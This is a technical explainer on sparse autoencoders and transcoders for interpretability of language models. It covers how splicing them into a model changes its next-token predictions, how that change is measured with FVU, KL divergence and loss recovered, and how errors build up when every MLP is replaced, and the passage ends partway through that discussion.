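# Running Language Models Through Sparse Autoencoders and Transcoders: Changed Predictions and Faithfulness to the Original Model

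## What it means to run a language model through a sparse substitute

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are neural networks trained to imitate one part of a language model. They build each output from a few active units out of thousands or millions, and people can often tell what a given unit responds to. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. A researcher can run text through a language model and watch which units become active. The researcher can also replace the value that the model computed with the imitation's output, then let the rest of the model run on that output.

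The *original model* is the language model with nothing replaced. A *substitute* is a learned component whose output replaces one of the original model's values. The next-token prediction then comes partly or wholly from the substitute. The prediction may change, and even if it doesn't, the substitute may have reached it by different steps than the original model.

### One forward pass

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the current sum at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions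 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head linearly transforms the stream at the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted mixture of the results to the stream at the current token. The weights, called the attention pattern, depend on the stream too. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimensions. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the neurons, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and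 the softmax function converts the logits into a probability distribution over the next token.

For a model with two layers, at one position and ignoring normalization (a rescaling of the stream before each part), the pass looks like this:

$$x_1 = e + h_1, \qquad y_1 = \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_1)$$

$$x_2 = x_1 + y_1 + h_2, \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2)$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(x_2 + y_2)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two attention parts, and $x$ and $y$ are the input and output of each MLP. The input to the second attention part already includes $y_1$. A change to $y_1$ therefore affects the logits directly through the sum, and indirectly through $h_2$ and through $\mathrm{MLP}_2$, whose input also changes.

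### Why researchers turned from neurons to sparse features

It is hard to explain an MLP neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active.

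One hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of any further features must overlap with others and interfere. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

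Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons were rarely active, but the neurons remained polysemantic. To explain why, they consider four equally common kinds of context, each calling for a different next token, and a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the model predicts the right token for that kind and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it tends to produce the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing here is in superposition. They therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units after training.

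### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from some point in the model and re-creates it as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the feature reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it writes. There are usually far more features than dimensions in $x$. Training minimizes

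$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of features active per token, small, but a count gives no gradient to train on, so the penalty uses the sum instead. Neither term includes the model's next-token prediction, so an SAE can reach a low loss without direct pressure to preserve what later layers need.

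Two groups applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Recovering 4,096 feature activations from 512 numbers has no unique answer unless nearly all the activations are required to be zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs mainly to the residual streams of two Pythia models. They had a language model describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active. SAE features scored higher than single dimensions of the stream, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost vanished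 by the final layer. Some features also affected the output as their descriptions would suggest. For example, removing one that responds to apostrophes lowered the logit of the token "s" more than any other.

### From what a vector contains to what a layer computes

An SAE breaks a single vector into features but doesn't show how the layer produced that vector. This limits its use for finding circuits, the small networks of interacting features behind a particular behaviour. Suppose that one SAE sits before an MLP and another after it. Each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the usual measure of influence between two such features, the earlier activation times a gradient, holds only for the input being tested, because the gradient through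 the MLP changes from input to input. A test on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$.

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

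$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Others had proposed the idea earlier, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it in detail. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, likewise distinguishes decomposing a model's representations, as SAEs do, from decomposing its computations. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of that size.

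The gain for circuit analysis follows from the two-layer sketch. Take feature $j$ of the second transcoder, with reading direction $r_j$. Before its ReLU, its activation is $r_j \cdot x_2$ plus a constant, and because $x_2$ is a sum, the dot product splits into one piece for each of $e$, $h_1$, $y_1$ and $h_2$. If the first transcoder is a good enough copy of the first MLP, its output can take the place of $y_1$. Each feature $i$ of that transcoder has an activation $z_i$ and a writing direction $w_i$, so, leaving constants aside,

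$$r_j \cdot y_1 \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i \,(r_j \cdot w_i).$$

The factor $z_i$ depends on the prompt, while $r_j \cdot w_i$ depends only on the trained weights. The nonlinearity of the MLP now affects only how active feature $i$ is, and the effect of that activation on the input of feature $j$ is linear.

Features also influence one another across positions through attention heads. A head multiplies the stream at position $s$ by a fixed matrix and by one attention weight, then carries the result to position $t$. The attention weight depends nonlinearly on the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues hold it at the value it had on the prompt, so the route through the head is also linear. As a result, their circuits trace which information a head moves but not why the head attended where it did.

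They tested the method by trying to identify features without seeing any text that activated them. For one feature in a transcoder of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, they traced contributions back to features in the lowest layer. They interpreted those from the weights alone by calculating which vocabulary tokens would directly activate each one. This indicated that the current token was a semicolon, the previous token was a year, and a surname and an opening bracket came earlier. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside bracketed citations, and the texts confirmed this when they checked them afterwards. They acknowledge that a handful of such case studies is not a systematic evaluation. The approximation sign in the formula also matters, because the weights $r_j \cdot w_i$ describe the transcoders, and a transcoder that reproduces an MLP's outputs may not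 compute them by the same steps, a property called mechanistic faithfulness.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, built their analysis on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. For layer $\ell$,

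$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. In the two-layer model, $\hat{y}_1$ is computed from the first layer's features alone, while $\hat{y}_2$ is the sum of contributions from both layers' features. If every matrix from an earlier layer to a later one is zero, the CLT reduces to ordinary per-layer transcoders.

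All layers train together. The reconstruction loss is $\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2$, and the sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the writing vectors of feature $i$ into one, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count of active features than a plain sum does. The length of the writing vectors appears in it because training could otherwise shrink the activations, lengthen the vectors to compensate, and lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.

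Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. L0 was 88 in the first and 235 in the second, so fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active for any one token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a variant that sets the number of active features directly. It pools the features of all $L$ layers and keeps the $L \cdot k$ with the highest scores, so the number kept in each layer can vary. CLTs need a lot of memory because each feature has a writing vector for every layer from its own to the last. Lindsey and colleagues note that memory for these vectors grows with the square of the number of layers.

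### Three ways to use a substitute

The same trained transcoder can serve in three ways that differ in what happens to the original values. In the two-layer model, with $\mathrm{TC}_1$ and $\mathrm{TC}_2$ as the transcoders of the two MLPs, they look like this:

| Use | Added to the stream at layer 1 | Added to the stream at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading features on the side | $\mathrm{MLP}_1(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2)$ |
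| Splicing one substitute, at layer 1 | $\mathrm{TC}_1(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2')$ |
| Replacing every MLP | $\mathrm{TC}_1(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{TC}_2(x_2')$ |

When a researcher only reads features, the substitute receives a copy of $x_1$, and the researcher records the substitute's feature activations and discards its output. The model runs on its own values, so its prediction doesn't change. A researcher can also edit the model without replacing $x_1$ with the substitute's output. Cunningham and colleagues changed selected features by adding to the stream only the change in each feature's activation times that feature's direction, so whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct stayed in the stream.

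Splicing discards the original value. With a transcoder at layer 1, $\hat{y}_1$ replaces $y_1$ in the sum, so the next MLP input becomes $x_2' = x_1 + \hat{y}_1 + h_2'$. The attention output has changed to $h_2'$ because the second attention part now reads a stream that contains $\hat{y}_1$. From there on, the model's own layers run on an input slightly different from the one they would have received. A transcoder makes the original MLP unnecessary, but with an SAE on the MLP output the MLP still has to run, because the SAE needs $y_1$ to produce the copy that replaces it. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the most, since its output takes the place of the whole running sum at that position, including the embedding and everything that attention has contributed.

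Ameisen and colleagues call a model with every MLP replaced by a transcoder a *replacement model*. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ are gone, and only the original embedding, attention, normalization and unembedding remain. Attention recomputes its patterns from the altered stream. The pass is identical to the one with a single splice up to $x_2'$. $\mathrm{TC}_2$, which was trained only on streams from the original model, then receives $x_2'$, which carries the first transcoder's error. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also build a version for one prompt at a time that adds back what each transcoder misses as an error term.

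## How one substituted layer changes the prediction, and how the change is measured

A researcher who inserts one substitute into a language model can measure the change in two ways. The reconstruction error is the distance between the substitute's output and the value it replaced. The change in prediction is the difference between the model's next-token probability distributions with and without the substitute. These measurements often don't match, since a small reconstruction error can change the prediction a lot and a large one can barely change it.

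### Error at the splice

Most papers report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or as its complement, variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over token positions, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect copy scores 0, and a substitute that always outputs $\bar{x}$ scores 1. For a transcoder, the MLP's output $y$ replaces $x$ in the formula.

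FVU adds up squared distances, so the directions in which activations vary most dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this can be. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. As a result, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE copies that component almost perfectly, and this conceals its errors elsewhere. If the component holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

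$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.89% and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero. An SAE that leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained therefore has a total FVU of about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.04%. A researcher would report that it explains 99.96% of the variance.

FVU also depends on the units used. OpenAI's public SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each vector before encoding it. For one of them, Delisle and Tan found that, in the model's own units, FVU outside the main component was 10.9 times the total FVU, but after rescaling it was 1.03 times the total. Some papers also use one definition for training and another for evaluation. *SharedSAE* (2026), which describes a single set of features for several models, divides each position's error by the squared length of that position's vector during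 training, but uses the pooled formula above for evaluation. These differences make percentages from different papers hard to compare. Even a carefully computed FVU doesn't measure the change in the prediction, because it is calculated without the later layers.

### Error in the prediction

Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution after splicing. Three measures compare them directly.

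Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. If the original model gives probability $p_t$ to the token $t$ that comes next in the text, and the spliced model gives it $q_t$, their losses on that token are $-\ln p_t$ and $-\ln q_t$, so splicing raises the loss by $\ln(p_t/q_t)$ nats. Researchers average this over many tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, and it equals the number of equally likely tokens among which a guess would have the same loss. An increase of 0.1 nats in the average loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

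The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it doesn't depend on which token comes next in the text. A simpler measure, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions at which the two models have the same most likely token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and splicing changes their probabilities as follows.

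| Token | Original, $p$ | Spliced, $q$ | $\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If B is the correct token, cross-entropy falls from 1.204 to 0.916 nats, a drop of 0.288, so the splice improves the model by this measure. If A is correct, cross-entropy rises by 0.182 nats, and if C is correct, it stays the same. Token A remains the most likely in every case, so top-1 agreement shows no change. The KL divergence is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.3 × 0.288, or 0.023 nats, which shows that the distribution changed slightly.

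Cross-entropy uses only the last column's entry for the token that came next. KL averages the whole column, weighted by the original model's probabilities, so it equals the average increase in loss when the next token is sampled from the original model's predictions.

Each of the three measures misses some changes in the prediction. The change in cross-entropy can be zero or negative even when the prediction changes a great deal, and over many tokens the rises and falls cancel. KL can't cancel like this, but it gives little weight to tokens that had low probability in the original model. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, its term adds only 0.0023 nats, even if that token is the one the researcher wants to explain. Top-1 agreement misses losses of confidence and reordering below first place, but it registers a swap between two nearly tied top tokens. If their probabilities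 are 0.41 and 0.40, the top token changes although KL is only 0.00025. Such a swap can still matter when a model generates text by always choosing its most likely token, because the changed token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Researchers usually compute these measures on fixed text, where this doesn't happen.

A mean KL also doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. A mean of 0.05 nats could come from a small change at every token, or from changes of 5 nats at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere. A circuit analysis of a single prompt depends on the KL for that prompt, which the mean doesn't give.

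### Loss recovered depends on its baseline

It is hard to tell whether an increase of 0.2 nats is large, so many papers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. *Loss recovered* does this. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on a training method for SAEs, gives the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's cross-entropy, $H^{*}$ is the cross-entropy after splicing, and $H_0$ is the cross-entropy with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0 nats, the splice recovers 6.8 of the 7.0 nats lost by zeroing the activation, or 97%. Yet perplexity rises 22% from the original model's, from 20.1 to 24.5.

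The percentage is high because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream deprives the later layers of everything the earlier ones computed, and almost any rough copy is better than that. *SharedSAE* instead sets 0% at the loss when the average activation vector replaces the original. If that loss were 5.0 nats in the example, the same splice would score 90%. For a single MLP, the percentage can be misleadingly low. Suppose that zeroing an MLP's output raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1, because the rest of the stream is intact. A transcoder that brings the loss to 3.05 then scores just 50%, although it raises the loss a quarter as much as the splice that scored 97%.

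The score can also exceed 100%. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on a different SAE training method, reports scores of 100% or more for most of the SAEs it tested, meaning the spliced model's loss was no higher than the original's. The predictions may still have differed, and the paper reports a separate score based on KL divergence. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports the raw increase in cross-entropy alongside loss recovered, so readers can judge the size of the change without knowing how high the baseline's loss was.

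*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the change by how much training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. The OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Measured against zeroing, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of the spliced GPT-4. Making this comparison requires knowing how loss falls with compute in that family of models, and for commercial models usually only the developer knows this. Like any measure based on loss, it also can't distinguish between two models that have equal loss but make different predictions.

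### Whether to aim for the same distribution or the same loss

Researchers disagree about whether a good substitute should preserve the whole distribution or only the loss. Those who favor KL argue that a faithful copy should make the same predictions, including the wrong ones. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.3 both before and after splicing. The original model gives 0.69 to one wrong token and 0.01 to another, and splicing swaps these two values. Cross-entropy hasn't changed and loss recovered is 100%, but KL is 2.88 nats, and the two models would usually output different tokens.

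Some researchers may prefer loss because some of a model's output may not be worth explaining. If the original model gives the correct token far more probability than the spliced model does, the original probably computed something useful that the substitute failed to reproduce. A difference among incorrect tokens may just be a by-product of training, and a simple explanation could reasonably leave it out. Defenders of KL can answer that people often want to understand a model's confident mistakes, and that KL already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability.

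The two measures are closely related. If $r_t$ is the frequency with which token $t$ really follows in a given context, the average increase in cross-entropy is

$$\sum_t r_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t} \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;+\; \sum_t (r_t - p_t)\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t} .$$

The last sum is zero if the original model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so the measures differ only where the original model is wrong about the text. For example, a splice that happened to correct the original model's errors would lower the loss but raise KL.

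Loss is enough to measure how much of the model's ability survives the splice. KL is better when the substitute is meant to explain the original model, because the original's errors also need explaining. To judge how much divergence is harmless noise, a researcher also needs to know what other changes of similar size would do.

### What one splice costs

Delisle and Tan measured the effect of a single splice in nine models under the same conditions. They trained each SAE on the residual stream at the output of a middle layer, using 5 million activation vectors from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each SAE had four times as many features as the stream has dimensions. All were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero, with $k$ at 64. They replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions on 256 held-out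 passages and recorded the increase in cross-entropy over about 18,000 predictions.

They also tested a variant in which the first principal component of each activation bypasses the SAE. They subtracted this component, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the component back before the later layers ran. In the table, "main direction" means the first principal component, and the perplexity column is calculated from the increase in loss from the standard splice.

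| Model | FVU, total | FVU outside main direction | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Splice cost with bypass (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 19.2% | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 17.3% | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 26.9% | 0.213 |
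| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 8.4% | 0.078 |

A splice in one layer raised perplexity by 8 to 27%. The Pythia models allow a comparison with model size, similar to the one Gao and colleagues made with compute. The splice raises the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, slightly above the 3.190 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

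Total FVU is a poor guide to how much splicing degrades a model's predictions. Gemma-2-9B has the highest FVU of the nine models but the least degradation, while Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the lowest FVU but more degradation than five of the others. Leaving the main direction out of the FVU calculation doesn't help much, since Pythia-70M then has the best reconstruction but the second-highest degradation. Models differ in how much reconstruction errors affect their predictions, so the same FVU can correspond to different amounts of degradation.

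The bypass helps Qwen-2.5-7B most, reducing the prediction error that substitution adds by 44%, compared with 0.6 to 10.6% in the other models. The standard SAE already copied the main component almost exactly, so most of the gain probably comes from freeing features to represent the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features were at least partly aligned with the main component, which left almost none for anything else. When Delisle and Tan gave the bypass version one feature fewer, so that both versions used 64 numbers per token, it kept 99.4% of its reconstruction gain in Qwen.

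These figures are for small SAEs trained on little data. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 40 billion tokens, and longer training or more features would probably lower the figures. Each figure also comes from one training run and one kind of text. All of them are for a single splice, so they don't include the errors that accumulate when a researcher replaces many layers at once.

### Why errors of the same size have different effects

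Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the error at one position. If it is small, the later layers respond to it almost linearly. The logits change by $\Delta \approx J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each logit per small change in each dimension of $x$. The effect on the distribution is then approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t p_t \Delta_t^2 - \Big(\sum_t p_t \Delta_t\Big)^2\Big],$$

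which is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For the three-token example, the formula gives 0.022 nats, close to the exact value of 0.023.

This quantity depends on the direction of $\delta$ as well as its length, because $J$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the model chooses between two tokens, each with probability 0.5. One unit along the first dimension changes the difference between the logits by 5, and one unit along the second changes it by 0.1. An error of 0.2 along the first dimension moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, with a KL of 0.12. The same error along the second moves them to 0.505 and 0.495, with a KL of 0.00005. The KL differs by a factor of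 more than 2,000, even though FVU is the same in both cases.

Real SAEs show the same effect to a lesser degree. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error closely tracked both KL and the increase in loss when they changed only the number of features. But when they compared different kinds of SAE with the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs had the lowest loss after splicing. Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Their bypass reduced the error outside the main direction by only 2.2% but reduced the harm from splicing by 8.3%, so the error it removed seems to have been unusually harmful. One possible reason is that many later positions attend to the tokens with massive activations, so an error at one of these tokens can reach all of those positions.

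A natural question is whether SAE errors tend to fall in harmful directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined a test that Wes Gurnee had devised earlier that year to answer it. The test starts from an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which lies at some distance $\epsilon$ from $x$. It compares the KL from splicing in $\hat{x}$ with the KL from splicing in a random point at the same distance:

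$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \epsilon u, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = 1,$$

where $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction. Both points have the same reconstruction error, so any difference in KL must come from the direction. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the SAE's reconstruction changed the prediction about two to four and a half times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when the test altered only one token's activation, so it didn't arise just from errors building up over many tokens. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. If he was right, SAEs were systematically losing things that the later layers needed, and lower reconstruction error would not necessarily fix this.

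Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random error. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a random direction spreads its length evenly over all of them. Most of the random error therefore falls in directions where the model's activations hardly vary, and the later layers may barely respond to changes there. If so, almost any realistic error would change the prediction more than the random error does.

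Lee and Heimersheim wanted random directions that resemble how real activations differ. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier moved $x$ towards another activation, along $x_{\text{other}} - x$. That direction contains $-x$, so the perturbation partly erases the original activation, and it changed the output more than perturbations without this component. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations, neither of which was $x$. In one version they used real activations, and in the other they used synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two of them is also a combination of features, which makes it a fairer comparison for an SAE's error.

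Over about 2 million tokens, these perturbations changed the prediction much more than random perturbations drawn evenly from all directions, and generally about as much as the SAE's reconstruction did. The KL was nearly the same in layer 6, but a gap sometimes remained in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why it varied by layer. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

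SAE errors probably aren't much worse than realistic errors of the same size, at least in GPT-2 small, but they aren't clearly better either. Training on reconstruction alone doesn't seem to push the error into directions that have little effect on later layers. SAEs trained to match the original model's output do this more successfully, and often have a low KL despite a large reconstruction error.

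Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors step by step to see how the effect grows. KL typically stayed almost flat at first, then rose. A model can therefore tolerate a small error, and doubling the error may more than double its effect. Among ordinary SAEs, sparser ones produced errors that changed the output more at the same length. The model may not tolerate small errors everywhere, though. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and found that they lacked the flat region that surrounds real ones. Even realistic combinations of features did not fully reproduce real activations.

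### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues found that much of the error can be predicted from the activation, so it is not just random noise. They studied existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations, fitting linear regressions on 150,000 of them and testing the predictions on the rest.

One regression predicted the squared length of the error from $x$. It explained between 70 and 95% of the variance, depending on the SAE and the layer. Another used a matrix $B$ to predict the error vector itself, which gives a decomposition of the activation into three parts:

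$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n$$

Here $Bx$ is the linearly predictable part of the error and $n$ is the rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. The matrix $B$ explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone doesn't account for $Bx$. If it did, $Bx$ would be a shortened copy of $x$ and their cosine similarity would be 1, but it was only about 0.5. SAEs seem to consistently fail to learn some parts of the activation space.

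In the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part of the error contains features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, and that the nonlinear part mostly doesn't. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences fit the hypothesis, but they are small.

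Both parts of the error, $Bx$ and $n$, affect the prediction. On Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added one or the other back to the reconstruction before splicing it in, and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy this recovered. Each recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, with the linear part, $Bx$, perhaps recovering slightly more. So the later layers don't filter out $n$, the part of the error that is hardest to predict. Adding $Bx$ back isn't a solution, because it is a dense function of the whole activation and doesn't provide interpretable features.

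If the trend continues, making SAEs wider at the same sparsity will not eliminate the increase in prediction loss from splicing one in. Gao and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when their formulas for how reconstruction error falls with SAE size fitted much better with a constant term that scaling doesn't remove. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise. Choosing the active features better doesn't seem to be enough either. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, total FVU fell by 3 to 5% but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They had more success predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs on the attention, MLP and residual stream that feed into the layer, which explained up to about 10% of the total error.

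Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors aren't spread evenly over a text. Earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage. Delisle and Tan cut their passages off at 128 tokens, so the same splices could harm predictions more in a long document.

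## Replacing every MLP: errors that accumulate from layer to layer

After a single splice, every later layer still runs the original model's computation. The uncorrected replacement model replaces every MLP with a transcoder, so most of the later computation comes from transcoders too. Each transcoder receives a residual stream that earlier transcoders have already changed, and nothing corrects their errors.

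### How one layer's error reaches the next

In the two-layer model, the first transcoder receives the correct input $x_1$, because nothing before it has changed. Its error is

$$\varepsilon_1 = \mathrm{TC}_1(x_1) - \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_1).$$

This error enters the stream and changes the second attention output from $h_2$ to $h_2'$, so the input to the second transcoder is off by

$$x_2' - x_2 = \varepsilon_1 + (h_2' - h_2).$$

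Attention can also spread an error at one token to later tokens. The error changes the information they copy from that token, and it may change which tokens they attend to.

The second transcoder's output then differs from the original $y_2$ for two reasons:

$$\mathrm{TC}_2(x_2') - \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2) = \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}_2(x_2') - \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2')}_{\text{fresh error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2') - \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_2)}_{\text{inherited error}}$$

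The inherited error is the change that the altered input would have caused in the original MLP's output. Even a perfect second transcoder would reproduce it. The fresh error is the transcoder's own mistake, which may be larger than it was in training because $x_2'$ is an unfamiliar input. JumpReLU makes the fresh error worse because its output jumps at the threshold. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5, moving its input from 0.49 to 0.51 moves its activation from 0 to 0.51.

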